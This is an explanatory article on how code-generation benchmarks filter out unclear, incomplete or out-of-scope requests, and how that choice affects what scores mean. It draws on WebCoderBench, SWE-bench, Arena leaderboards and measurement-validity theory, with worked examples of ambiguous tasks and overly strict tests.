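# Filtering unclear, incomplete and out-of-scope tasks from code-generation benchmarks

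## What is filtered out, and what a benchmark score is meant to show

A code-generation benchmark is a collection of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers and companies use these benchmarks to compare AI models that write software. Each task has a request, which is the text and any attachments that describe what to build or fix, and a grader, which is whatever scores the code the model writes. The model's average score over all the tasks is its leaderboard score.

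Some benchmark builders write the requests themselves or have a language model write them. Others collect requests from people who actually wanted the software, such as messages to a commercial chatbot or bug reports from an open-source project. Collected requests are real, but some are unusable, so builders filter them before publishing. They remove requests that are too unclear to grade, such as some that are only two words long, and requests that depend on an image, link or file nobody has, such as a picture the user forgot to attach. They also remove requests that call for a language, framework or device the benchmark does not cover, such as a program for a circuit board when the benchmark can only open web pages.

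In *How Should We Build A Benchmark?*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 code benchmarks from the decade to 2024 and found that nearly 70% took no steps to assure the quality of their data. People checked items by hand in fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks.

### How an answer gets its score

How much harm a bad request does depends a good deal on the grader.

Hidden tests are short programs, not shown to the model, that run the model's code and check that it behaves correctly. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects, uses hidden tests, as do its successors. The builders of one successor, SWE-bench Pro, draw tasks automatically from the change history of a set of code repositories. According to OpenAI, a solution must pass new tests for the feature without breaking what already worked. Grading takes little effort because nobody needs to read the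 code. But the tests were written around one developer's solution, and if they require a detail that isn't in the request, a model can solve the problem and still fail.

Faults in the original SWE-bench evaluation made some tasks impossible, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To fix this, OpenAI released a smaller set of tasks that human reviewers had validated, which it announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

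Impossible tasks matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If, for illustration, one task in ten were impossible, those tasks would have made up about 13% of a leading model's failures at the start of that period and about half at the end.

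Hidden tests also need specific requirements to check, and a request for "a timer app" provides very few, since many different timers would satisfy it. For open-ended requests like this, some benchmark builders write a checklist and have a language model apply it. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for web applications. One of its requests is for a minimalist Pomodoro timer (a timer for dividing work into short sessions) in tomato red and light yellow, with a sound at the end. The checklist of functions for this request has five entries: set the duration, start, pause, reset, and play the sound. Separate lists cover the page's appearance and content.

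Three language models drafted these lists. Human experts then merged the drafts, added anything the user had explicitly mentioned that the models had missed, and kept points that at least two of the three models considered essential. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, which was also one of the three drafters, grades each answer by reading the code and marking which entries it passes. The score on each list is the percentage of entries passed. Most models have no visual score for 485 of the requests, presumably because those users said nothing about appearance.

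The checklists carry only about 36% of the weight in WebCoderBench's overall score. The rest goes to 21 measures of general quality, such as loading speed, accessibility and tidy layout, which apply to any web page regardless of what the user wanted. Even when a request cannot be fulfilled, a model can therefore earn a fair share of the score with a well-made page that has no relevant content.

Human votes are the remaining option. On WebDev Arena, a public site that opened in December 2024, a user types a request, two models each build an application, and the user tries both and votes for the better one. Arena, the organisation behind the site (formerly LMArena), turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each model *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and sets the probability that model *i* beats model *j* at

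P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)).

The leaderboard lists the strengths that best fit all the votes. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* explains that voters in Code Arena, the site's successor, judge whether the application works, whether it is easy to use and how faithfully it matches the request.

An unclear request is less of a problem here, because the person who wrote it can also be the judge, and they know what they meant by "make it like the other one". Some requests will still be hopeless, but it's impossible to tell how many from the votes, because users can vote "both bad" whether the request or the code was at fault. About 18% of votes on WebDev Arena were for "both bad", and Arena attributes many of those to code that failed to compile or could not find its software libraries.

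### What WebCoderBench's builders threw away

WebCoderBench is a useful case because its builders published their exclusion rules with examples. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 requests from one week of traffic on an industrial partner's online language-model service. They describe this traffic as anonymised and filtered, but do not say what the earlier filter removed.

Some of these were conversations over several turns, which are hard to reuse because a message like "Fix the button" makes sense only alongside the broken button that one particular model produced. Human experts, with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore merged each conversation into a single request. They kept the opening message and any later message that added a function, and dropped requests for repairs and chatter such as "continue". Where two messages contradicted each other, they followed the later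 one. Gemini's instructions were to keep the user's wording, including typos, as far as possible.

Three experts then reviewed each request and, by majority vote, marked it usable or not. The builders also removed duplicates, using MinHash to find nearly identical texts and a small language model to find the same request in different words. In the end, 1,572 requests remained, or 31% of the sample.

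The reviewers' guidelines list four grounds for marking a request "not usable". One is ambiguity or incoherence, as when a user uploads an HTML file without saying what to do with it, or asks for an "infinite block map" without explaining further. Another is missing material, as when a user asks for a website to commemorate military training, with a photo wall that must show only the uploaded pictures, but hasn't uploaded any.

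Reviewers also rejected requests for anything other than an ordinary web page in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, which browsers handle without further tools. The guidelines give the example of an interactive demo for an ESP32-S3 microcontroller with a particular display and touch panel. The last ground for rejection is that an experienced front-end developer cannot quickly work out the main function of what is requested. "Toilet Man" fails this test, while "Implement a Tetris game" and a request for a small Bomberman-style game pass.

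The last ground overlaps heavily with the one about ambiguity, and Liu and colleagues combine the two in the paper's main text as requests that are "incomprehensible". A request can be short or vague and still be kept. The shortest one kept is three characters long, and 78 carry the label "vague", which the guidelines illustrate with a wish for a tool to improve one's efficiency at work. The reviewer recognises what the Tetris request refers to but not what "Toilet Man" refers to, so the rule depends on who is reviewing. "Toilet Man" may well refer to the toilet-headed characters of *Skibidi Toilet*, an animated web series popular with children, in which case the request was about as clear to its author as "Tetris" is to a programmer.

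Liu and colleagues report that filtering reduced 5,000 requests to 1,572, but they don't report how many each rule removed. The 3,428 missing requests could be mostly duplicates, requests about circuit boards, or requests like "Toilet Man". The reviewers may never have recorded their reasons, because the guidelines called for only a single True or False on each request. Outsiders cannot reconstruct those reasons because the data are not public.

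Duplicates would be the least worrying explanation. When Arena removed repeated prompts from its data, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the leaderboard changed only by a few minor swaps in rank. Many of those repeats were sample prompts from the site's front page, so this is only a rough comparison with WebCoderBench.

### What a score is evidence of

Whether it was right to discard more than two thirds of the sample depends on what the score is for. Specialists in educational testing have worked for decades on what test scores are for, and much of their vocabulary also applies to code-generation benchmarks.

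An ability such as "building the web applications people ask for" is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, the way one measures a person's height. A score on WebCoderBench's 1,572 tasks is at best an indicator of the construct. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the score. Messick insisted in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the score's meaning, not of the test as such. "Is WebCoderBench valid?" is therefore not quite a proper question until somebody says what they want to conclude from the score.

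Construct-irrelevant variance, one of two major threats to validity that Messick identified, means that scores differ for reasons other than the ability being tested. If a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading, poor readers get low marks for knowledge they actually have. Scores can also be too high, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test. Both problems occur in code benchmarks. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task harder for reasons unrelated to coding ability, while a task is artificially easy for a model whose training data included the solution. OpenAI gave this kind of contamination as a reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

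Construct under-representation is the opposite problem, where the test is too narrow to cover the whole ability. For example, an examiner who gives a driving test in an empty car park may score every manoeuvre accurately and still learn little about how the candidate copes with traffic. Messick held that both threats are present in all assessments, so a benchmark builder can hope to reduce them but not eliminate them.

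Researchers have recently begun to hold AI benchmarks to these standards. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. To address both threats, they recommend that benchmark builders measure the intended ability "and only" that ability, sample tasks that represent the whole of it, and acknowledge whatever they leave out.

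In practice, 78.2% of the 445 benchmarks came with a definition of what they measure, but only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measure it. Rules were used to select at least some items in 46.2% of the benchmarks, which is what a filter does, while 17.1% used at least some random sampling. These percentages are rough because a single expert judged most papers, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two experts coded (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

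WebCoderBench used both methods, first drawing 5,000 requests at random and then filtering them. The random sample roughly matched the mix of requests in a week of the partner's traffic, but filtering changed that mix. The size of the change can't be determined without the missing breakdown.

Under the 55-point checklist that Cao and colleagues drew up for code benchmarks, each task should fall within the benchmark's scope, and the tasks together should cover the abilities under study. Filtering helps meet the first requirement but can easily reduce coverage. Some filtering is still needed, because even MBPP, a highly cited set of Python problems, contains a task that falls outside the ability the benchmark was built to test.

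Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use slightly different terms, "construct irrelevance" and "coverage deficiency", and focus more on the claim drawn from a score. An imperfect measurement can still support a narrow claim. For example, they argue that success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

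This is fairly generous when applied to WebCoderBench. The benchmark gives decent support to the claim that GPT-5 outscored GLM-4.5 on requests for native web pages that a panel of experts found intelligible. Liu and colleagues also write that their data set faithfully captures real-world usage. The published evidence does not fully support that claim, because 69% of the sample was filtered out and they do not break down the reasons.

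### The price of removing a request

Removing flawed tasks reduces construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. But removing requests that are real but awkward can increase construct under-representation, where the benchmark covers too little of that ability. "Toilet Man" suggests that reviewers cannot always tell the two kinds of task apart.

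A little algebra shows what is at stake. Suppose that a share *d* of the collected tasks is flawed, and that a model passes a fraction *q* of these for reasons unrelated to its ability. Among the sound tasks, a share *a* is awkward (vaguely worded, say, or full of slang) and the rest are straightforward. The model passes a fraction *pₐ* of the awkward tasks and *pₛ* of the straightforward ones. The score that the builders would like to know is

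T = (1 − *a*)·*pₛ* + *a*·*pₐ*.

With no filter, the score is (1 − *d*)·T + *d*·*q*, which is off by *d*·(*q* − T). With an overzealous filter, which removes every flawed task and every awkward one, the score is *pₛ*, which is off by *a*·(*pₛ* − *pₐ*). So the overzealous filter is better than no filter only if the awkward tasks are few or models handle them about as well as the rest.

As an invented example, suppose two models are tested on a benchmark in which one task in ten is flawed and impossible to pass (*d* = 10%, *q* = 0), and one sound task in five is awkward (*a* = 20%).

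| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes straightforward tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Passes awkward tasks | 50% | 70% |
| Score the builders want (T) | 74% | 78% |
| Score with no filter | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| Score with the overzealous filter | 80% | 80% |

Without a filter, both scores are too low, but model B still correctly ranks ahead. The overly strict filter eliminates the difference between the models. Tasks that are impossible to pass lower every score by the same proportion and don't change the ranking, so they are mainly a problem for measuring how good a model is in absolute terms.

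Flawed tasks can distort a ranking when models pass them at different rates. If model A had memorised the answers to half of the flawed tasks, its unfiltered score would rise to 71.6% and it would overtake model B. A good filter removes flawed tasks and keeps awkward but sound ones. In practice, filters remove some sound tasks (false removals) and keep some flawed ones (missed defects).

A harder question is whether coping with an awkward request is part of the ability being measured. Messick called deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". Similarly, guessing what a user meant is irrelevant if a code benchmark is meant to measure writing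 correct programs to a specification, and its builder can reasonably remove loosely worded requests. But if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model serves people who type into a chat box, guessing what they meant is a large part of the ability.

Liu and colleagues clearly want their benchmark to reflect what people type into a chat box. Authenticity is one of their stated aims, and they deliberately kept vague requests. Models turned out to score higher on these than on clear ones. A benchmark builder with this aim has much less justification for discarding a request because it is hard to understand than one who wants to test programming to a specification.

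### Flawed tasks and tasks outside the scope

The request for the ESP32-S3 demo is sound, since a developer with the board could build the demo and test it. WebCoderBench can't use the request because its graders examine only web pages. The photo wall request would be unusable in any benchmark, because the page must show pictures that nobody has and so can't be graded fairly.

A rough way to tell a flawed task from an out-of-scope one is to ask whether a benchmark with different tools could grade the request exactly as written. If so, the request is sound, and removing it is a choice about scope. If no benchmark could grade it, the task is flawed.

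Two benchmarks made opposite but defensible choices about React, a popular framework for building web interfaces. According to Arena, WebDev Arena accepted only applications built with React. WebCoderBench forbids React because Liu and colleagues found that framework-specific code complicates automated analysis.

A task can also be out of scope because of its programming language, which doesn't make it defective. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are in Python, whereas the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro also cover Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

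A benchmark's scope can also change. By July 2026 Arena had extended Code Arena to databases and full back ends, the parts of an application that run on a server, and Liu and colleagues plan to add back-end tasks and common frameworks to WebCoderBench. Widening the scope will not make an incomplete task, such as a request for a photo wall with no photos supplied, any easier to grade.

Removing a flawed task doesn't change the target population, which is the whole set of requests the score is meant to represent. Removing a sound task because it is out of scope makes that population smaller, so the benchmark's builder has to narrow any claim based on the score. Willison noted in *WebDev Arena*, a blog post about the leaderboard, that it is actually a benchmark of React, TypeScript and Tailwind (a styling toolkit), although its name refers to web development. There is nothing wrong with a benchmark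 that narrow, but the name covers much more than the benchmark tests.

Liu and colleagues list the restriction to native front-end pages first among their limitations, but they don't say how many requests it excluded. If 50 of the 5,000 sampled requests needed a framework or device outside the benchmark's scope, excluding them would hardly affect what the score can tell us about the partner's users, but excluding 1,500 would leave out 30% of what those users wanted.

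## Deciding which languages, frameworks and devices are in scope

Benchmark builders should decide the scope and write it down before anyone reads the requests. Without a written scope, reviewers will each decide the borderline cases for themselves. One might keep a browser extension because developers write extensions in JavaScript, while another might reject it because it isn't a web page. Deciding late also invites bias, because builders who have seen the requests, and perhaps some models' answers, may be tempted to define the scope to exclude troublesome requests.

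The statement can be short. For a benchmark like WebCoderBench it might read:

The benchmark covers requests whose main result is a page that runs in a current desktop browser using only HTML, CSS and JavaScript files. If a request also needs a server, the page may use invented data, and the grader judges only the page. Phone apps, firmware, browser extensions and requests that require a framework are out of scope.

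### What the grader can handle and what the score has to support

A benchmark can only use requests whose answers its grader can score. It helps to consider separately what the grader can run, display and read. For WebCoderBench, the problem with React is reading it. A browser can run and display a finished React application, but WebCoderBench also analyses source code, measuring, among other things, the share of lines that are comments and the amount of unused JavaScript the page loads. Developers normally ship a React application as a compiled bundle, with the comments removed and React's own library included, so both measures would partly reflect the bundling. The grader can analyse native code the same way whichever model wrote it.

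The claim that a benchmark score has to support is usually a reason to widen the scope. Liu and colleagues want to make a claim about what real users ask for, and they give two further reasons for including only front-end pages. The first is that front-end functions cover most of what users need. That may well be true, but they give no figure, although they had a week of traffic to check it against. The second is that current models still struggle with complex full-stack work, meaning the page, the server and the database together. This is a weak reason to exclude such work, because hard tasks separate good models from mediocre ones unless every model scores near zero. The argument also goes out of date quickly, as Code Arena's expansion into back ends shows.

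Some requests in WebCoderBench need a server anyway. The data set has 40 requests for e-commerce sites and 13 for social media. It labels 43 requests "highly complex", and the guidelines' example of these is a team planning board that updates for all its users in real time. Liu and colleagues tested two agents with a prompt that asks for only the front end, with mock data in place of anything a server would supply. The resulting page can look like a shared planning board but can't share updates between users, so the score on such a task measures how well the model built the visible part.

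Models scored above average on the 43 highly complex requests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the requests' richer detail, though the absence of a working back end may also have helped. The prompt for the 12 ordinary models specifies native front-end languages and doesn't mention mock data, so those models had no instructions for handling the missing back end.

The ban on frameworks excludes a request for a React dashboard but not a request for a dashboard, even though both users may want the same thing. Few people other than programmers name a framework, so the rule probably removes more of programmers' requests than of other people's.

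### React by instruction, and a fixed list of libraries

WebDev Arena restricted the answers instead of the requests. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reproduces the system prompt, the instructions every model receives before the user's message. It required React, TypeScript and Tailwind, with all the code in one file and plain grey boxes in place of images. No user had to be turned away for naming the wrong framework, but when a user asked for Vue, a rival to React, both models had been told to use React. If one model followed the user and the other followed the system prompt, the vote was partly about which instruction a model should follow.

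*Dashboard2Code* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets a much tighter restriction. It gives a model a working data dashboard to click around in, then asks the model to write code that reproduces what it found. All 180 dashboards use Plotly and Dash, two open-source Python libraries for charts and data applications, and the written rules allow only three add-on libraries.

The grading method largely explains the choice of Plotly. Plotly keeps a structured description of every chart, so a program can compare the data, chart type, style and text of the copy with those of the original. Niu and colleagues rejected Tableau, a commercial dashboard product, because it offers no open, executable program to evaluate. They rejected React because developers can style the same dashboard in too many ways. They also wanted to limit the effect of models being weaker in languages other than Python. That is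 a sound reason because they set out to measure whether a model can explore a dashboard and rebuild it, and poor knowledge of a language would add differences in scores unrelated to that ability.

Narrowing the scope makes the benchmark less realistic. Niu and colleagues studied 50 dashboards from a public gallery but used none of them as tasks, because many depended on outside data and extra libraries. Only 58 of the benchmark's 180 dashboards come from real examples, and language models wrote the other 122. To their credit, they state plainly in the abstract that this is a Plotly and Dash benchmark.

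### The same requests as HTML and as React

The best evidence on how much the choice between HTML and React matters comes from *Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models the same 1,000 web requests in two settings. In one, the model built a React project, and in the other, it replied with a single HTML file. An automated agent then opened each result, clicked through it and scored how well it worked and how it looked.

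Nine models scored higher in HTML and four scored higher in React. On average, models scored about 1.6 points out of 100 higher in HTML, but the difference varied a lot by model. Gemini-3.1-Pro went from 64.9 in React to 73.5 in HTML, while Mimo-V2-Pro fell from 76.3 to 73.9 and from fifth place to eighth. The order of the models changed much less than the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 came first both times, the same four models took the top four places, and the rank correlation was about 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order).

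A benchmark in native HTML shows fairly well which models are better at web pages in general, but it is less reliable for predicting how well a particular model will do in React. Scores also depend on whether the pages are static or interactive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4.3 points higher on static pages than on interactive ones in React, but 8.9 points lower on static pages in HTML.

The two settings differed in more than the framework. Models in the React setting could also edit files, build the project, search the web and generate images, whereas models in the HTML setting had one reply and no tools. These results therefore can't show how much of Gemini's 8.6-point gap is due to React itself. The scoring is also rough. Yang and colleagues found that the automated scorer's overall preferences agreed with human ones in 61.6% of pairwise comparisons. Four models finished within 1.1 points of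 each other in HTML, which is too close for their order to be reliable. The comparison also leaves out users who needed a framework, because every request had passed an admission filter and could be built either way.

The React runs cost 2.5 to 3.5 times as much as the HTML runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the total was about $803 with React and $315 with HTML. A benchmark builder on a small budget could reasonably test everything in HTML and say so.

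### Three borderline requests

The wording of a scope statement matters most for borderline requests. One example is the ESP32-S3 touch-screen demo that WebCoderBench's guidelines exclude. A second, hypothetical example is a request for a web page that simulates the same demo. A third, which Arena quotes from Code Arena, is a request for a Chrome extension that gives Google Drive an animated cyberpunk look and groups important emails in Gmail.

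| Scope statement | ESP32 demo | Browser simulation | Chrome extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that a browser can open from native files | Out | In | Out |
| Anything written in HTML, CSS and JavaScript | Out | In | In |
| Software for any device, tested on the device or a simulator | In | In | In |

The ESP32 demo needs firmware, usually written in C or C++, so it falls outside both web scopes. To grade it, a benchmark builder would have to compile the program, load it onto a board, simulate touches and check the screen. This is possible, since simulators for ESP32 chips exist, but it takes a lot of work. Under WebDev Arena's system prompt, the same request would have produced a React page, which could at best show what the demo looks like.

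The simulation is in scope under all three statements, but a careless reviewer could easily exclude it. A filter that searches for "ESP32" would remove it along with the firmware request. Reviewers need to check where the finished program will run, because the hardware mentioned in a request doesn't determine that. WebCoderBench's reviewers seem to have understood this, since the data set keeps ten requests for interfaces to connected devices.

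The extension is the hardest of the three. It uses the right languages, so a scope defined by language would include it. But the grader has to install it in a browser before it does anything, and because it acts on Google's pages, the grader also needs a Google account and has to handle changes to Google's layout. A grader that only opens pages can read the extension's code but can't test what it does. Arena files the request under consumer products and treats it as ordinary web development, which is defensible as a description of what users want. For an automated benchmark, though, it is safer to define the scope by where the program runs than by its language.

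### How web scores compare with scores elsewhere

Leaving a platform out would matter less if web scores predicted how well models do on it. Several benchmarks now cover platforms that web benchmarks exclude, but only some of them help to show whether web scores predict performance there.

The SWE-bench team keeps separate leaderboards for its Python and multilingual benchmarks. The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories, while SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages. Separating them is good practice because readers can see which languages a score covers. However, a difference in scores between the two leaderboards would not isolate the effect of language, because the size of the fixes also differs. *MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average fix changes 47.8 lines in the multilingual set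 and 14.3 in the Python-only SWE-bench Verified.

Fakorede and colleagues built a benchmark of 407 real issues from 19 phone apps. The apps were written for Android or with React Native or Flutter, two toolkits for building one app for several kinds of phone. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, resolved between 3.23% and 4.23% of the issues, and no model resolved more than 5.69% even when told which files to change. By contrast, the SWE-bench team reports that a very simple agent had reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025.

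The average fix in MobileDev-Bench touches 12.9 files, against 1.2 in SWE-bench Verified, so the low scores don't show that these models can't write phone apps. When a fix involved a single file, the models resolved 12.7% to 15.5% of the issues, which is still poor but several times better. The tests may also have lowered the scores. In 348 of the 407 tasks, at least one test did not exist or could not run until the developer's fix was in place. A test in Java or Kotlin won't compile if it calls a function by a name that the model didn't choose, so some correct fixes may have failed only because they used a different name.

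The grader also limited the scope here. Fakorede and colleagues left out Android tests that need an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, because they doubted the results would be reproducible. The benchmark therefore covers the code of phone apps more than their behaviour on a phone.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a project at Alibaba, compares platforms more directly by testing the same ten models on five of them. The agent gets a running application or website and has to build a working copy. Each platform has 50 tasks, and the score is the average of the share of behavioural checks the copy passes and a score for its appearance. Here are five of the ten models, with each model's rank among all ten in brackets.

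| Model | Web | Android | Windows | macOS | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65 (1st) | 64 (1st) | 60 (1st) | 48 (1st) | 53 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 (2nd) | 54 (3rd) | 48 (2nd) | 33 (4th) | 33 (3rd) |
| GLM-5.3 | 44 (3rd) | 21 (9th) | 20 (8th) | 24 (8th) | 13 (8th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 39 (4th) | 55 (2nd) | 34 (4th) | 29 (6th) | 27 (5th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 (6th) | 53 (4th) | 47 (3rd) | 38 (2nd) | 37 (2nd) |

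GPT-6 Astra ranks first and Qwen3.7-Plus last on every platform, so web scores predict the best and worst models well. Web scores are much less useful for comparing models in the middle. For example, GLM-5.3 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 8 points on web but trails it by 13 to 32 points on every other platform.

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the web and each of the other four platforms is between 0.65 and 0.76, while correlations among those four range from 0.76 to 0.95. Model rankings on the web therefore differ most from the rest, although GLM-5.3 accounts for much of the difference. Without that model, the web correlations rise to between 0.80 and 0.92.

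GLM-5.3's web result may not be good evidence about web programming. The model received structured descriptions of each interface but no screenshots, so it had a good deal to gain from reading the original interface's source code, which agents could do only on the web.

Ten models are a small sample, and copying an existing application is a different job from building one from a two-line request. But the results suggest that web scores are decent evidence of how two models compare on other platforms when the gap between them is large, and poor evidence when it is small. The results are not evidence about firmware, where a program has to fit the memory and timing of a particular chip, so they give a builder who excludes the ESP32 request no reason to assume that a model with a good web score could handle it.

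### Broad names and moving scopes

The name WebDev Arena was broader than the benchmark, but it at least mentioned the web. Epoch AI now lists the evaluation as "Text Arena (Coding)". It explains on the same page that users vote on which model produces better websites, but anyone who sees only the label in a chart will take it for a general coding score. Programming languages raise the same problem. Fakorede and colleagues cite a count in which 95.8% of early code benchmarks target Python, so a high score on those is evidence about a model's ability in Python.

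A claim should state its scope, as in "better at native web pages". A claim that a model is "better at coding" needs evidence from other languages and devices, and the comparison between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly wrong such a claim can be without that evidence.

A benchmark's scope also changes when the product that supplies its requests changes. According to Arena, early users of Code Arena often asked for a single HTML page or a small component. Users now ask for multi-file React applications, and the models have tools for editing files, running code and searching the web. Arena acknowledges that the site no longer measures only whether models can write valid code.

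The mix of requests has also changed. Arena derived seven categories from more than 250,000 prompts collected over five months, and found that business websites, data tools and consumer products were gaining share while games and simulations were losing it. This shift can change a model's overall win rate because models have different strengths. GPT-5.5 High, for example, did especially well on games and simulations. Suppose a model wins 60% of its contests on games and 50% on everything else. If games fall from 40% of requests to 20%, its overall win rate drops from 54% to 52%, even though the model is as good as before.

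Arena responds by publishing a separate leaderboard for each category, which accounts for shifts between categories but not for changes within them. For example, the games category includes both single-file HTML games and multi-file React projects. A benchmark builder can deal with this by dating and numbering the scope statement, and issuing a new version whenever the permitted tools, frameworks or devices change.

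## Judging whether a request is too ambiguous to grade

A request within a benchmark's scope can still be too ambiguous to grade. This depends on the grader as much as on the wording. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and half of all competent developers would sort by surname and half by first name. If a human grader accepts either order, the ambiguity does no harm. But if a hidden test expects surname order, even a perfect programmer would pass only half the time, so the score partly measures luck.

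Reviewers need to ask whether the grader would fail a solution based on a sensible reading of the request. Reviewers who apply this standard will keep many vague requests and reject some that look precise.

### Vague, underspecified, contradictory and incomprehensible requests

A vague request states an aim but not what to build. WebCoderBench's guidelines include the example "Suggest ways to make my photos look more stylish." Nobody could write the correct answer in advance, though the user could easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

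An underspecified request asks for something definite but leaves out a detail that the grader requires and that a developer could not reasonably infer. One such request in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) points out that the request doesn't define "maximum" for a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The tests require the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, which is at least as sensible.

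A contradictory request makes demands that no program can satisfy together. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) created one in *When Prompts Go Wrong* by altering another MBPP problem to ask for the first duplicate in an array and then say to return the last one. A request can also contradict its grader, which is harder to spot because the text reads well. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a task whose description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

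With an incomprehensible request, the reader cannot tell what the user wants at all. WebCoderBench's reviewers put "Toilet Man" in this category.

### Two tests that require an exact message

OpenAI used the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520 to illustrate how badly a request and its tests can fit together. Scikit-learn is a Python library for machine learning, and the request concerns its TfidfVectorizer component, which turns documents into numbers according to the words they contain. A user had noticed that one of the component's functions accepted a `copy` parameter but ignored it and always behaved as if the value were "False". The user ended the report by asking whether they were missing something.

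A developer could reasonably make the parameter work, phase it out, or document that it has no effect. The maintainers phased it out. The hidden test, taken from their fix, passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed in a later version. The warning must contain the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence about removal in version 0.24. The maintainers settled on this wording in a discussion that the model cannot see, and OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible.

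This task has both an underspecified request and an overly strict test, one that rejects correct solutions because it requires an implementation detail the request never stated. Fixing only one of these faults would not be enough. If the test accepted any deprecation warning, it would still reject a solution that made the parameter work, which is the most literal response to a report titled "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer". If the request asked for a deprecation warning, developers still could not guess the exact wording the test requires.

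In a second task, django-15869, only the test is at fault. In *Deprecate length_is template filter in favor of length*, Pope asked the maintainers of Django, a Python web framework, to deprecate `length_is`, a small feature for checking the length of a value, and showed how to get the same result with the more flexible `length`. His request is clear about what to do but doesn't give the wording of the deprecation warning. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), the hidden test checks both the warning's type and its exact message, and human reviewers judged the test inadequate for that reason.

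Pope's examples contain everything the real warning recommends, so a good developer would probably write a warning with the same content but fail for phrasing it differently. Pope took on the fix himself, so he had no reason to specify the wording in advance. Many requests in open-source projects probably have similar gaps because people wrote them for colleagues or for themselves.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* uses the task to motivate a better automatic reviewer, but *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, shows directly that an overly strict test can lower a score. One of its tasks required a program to accept descriptions in a newer text format while still accepting an older one. The original tests also required the program to convert the older format for storage, which the request did not mention. After the builders dropped that requirement, three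 solutions by Anthropic's Opus that would have failed the original tests all passed, with no change to their code.

### What a developer could work out from the code

No request states everything, so reviewers have to separate the gaps a competent developer would fill from those that require a guess. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* ask reviewers to imagine an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the whole codebase but cannot ask for clarification. On the severity scale used for SWE-bench Verified, a request with a few blanks is acceptable if "there is a sensible interpretation" of what is required, but not if it leaves room for ambiguity about what a successful solution looks like.

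*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) applies a similar rule to each detail that the tests check. A detail is settled if the request states it or "leaves only one reasonable choice". This version is easier to apply because reviewers can ignore any gap that doesn't affect the score.

Deciding what counts as the only reasonable choice is still difficult. One example in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* is a bug report that a rounding function turns 2.5 into 2.0 instead of 3.0. The test also expects −2.5 to become −3.0, and the instructions treat this as a test that follows the request closely. That is debatable, because rounding halves away from zero gives −3, but rounding halves upwards, as JavaScript's built-in rounding function does, gives −2. A developer would need the function's documentation or its other uses in the code to know which was right.

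A developer can often settle such questions by reading the surrounding code. Scikit-learn normally keeps a deprecated feature for two releases, so a developer who had decided to deprecate `copy` could have worked out the version numbers in the warning, but not the rest of its wording.

Sometimes the existing code determines even the exact wording that a test expects. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* criticises another Django test for requiring an error message that includes "invalid int value: 'twelve'", which does not appear in the request. But the request was to restore the normal error format for a certain kind of command, and Python's own command-line library generates that message. A fix that restores the format will therefore produce the expected wording automatically, so the original reviewers had good reason to accept the test.

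A convention resolves an ambiguity only if it leads different developers to the same answer. In django-15869, no existing code produces the deprecation message that the test checks. When the coding agents Codex and Claude Code reviewed the task, they searched the repository, found that other deprecation tests also check exact messages, and concluded that this test was reasonable. The convention they found is real, but a developer could infer from it only that the warning should have a message and that a test should check it, not which words another developer chose.

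Access to the repository is useful but not sufficient for judging whether a request is too ambiguous to grade. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its investigating agents the repository partly so they could recognise ambiguity that a model could reasonably resolve.

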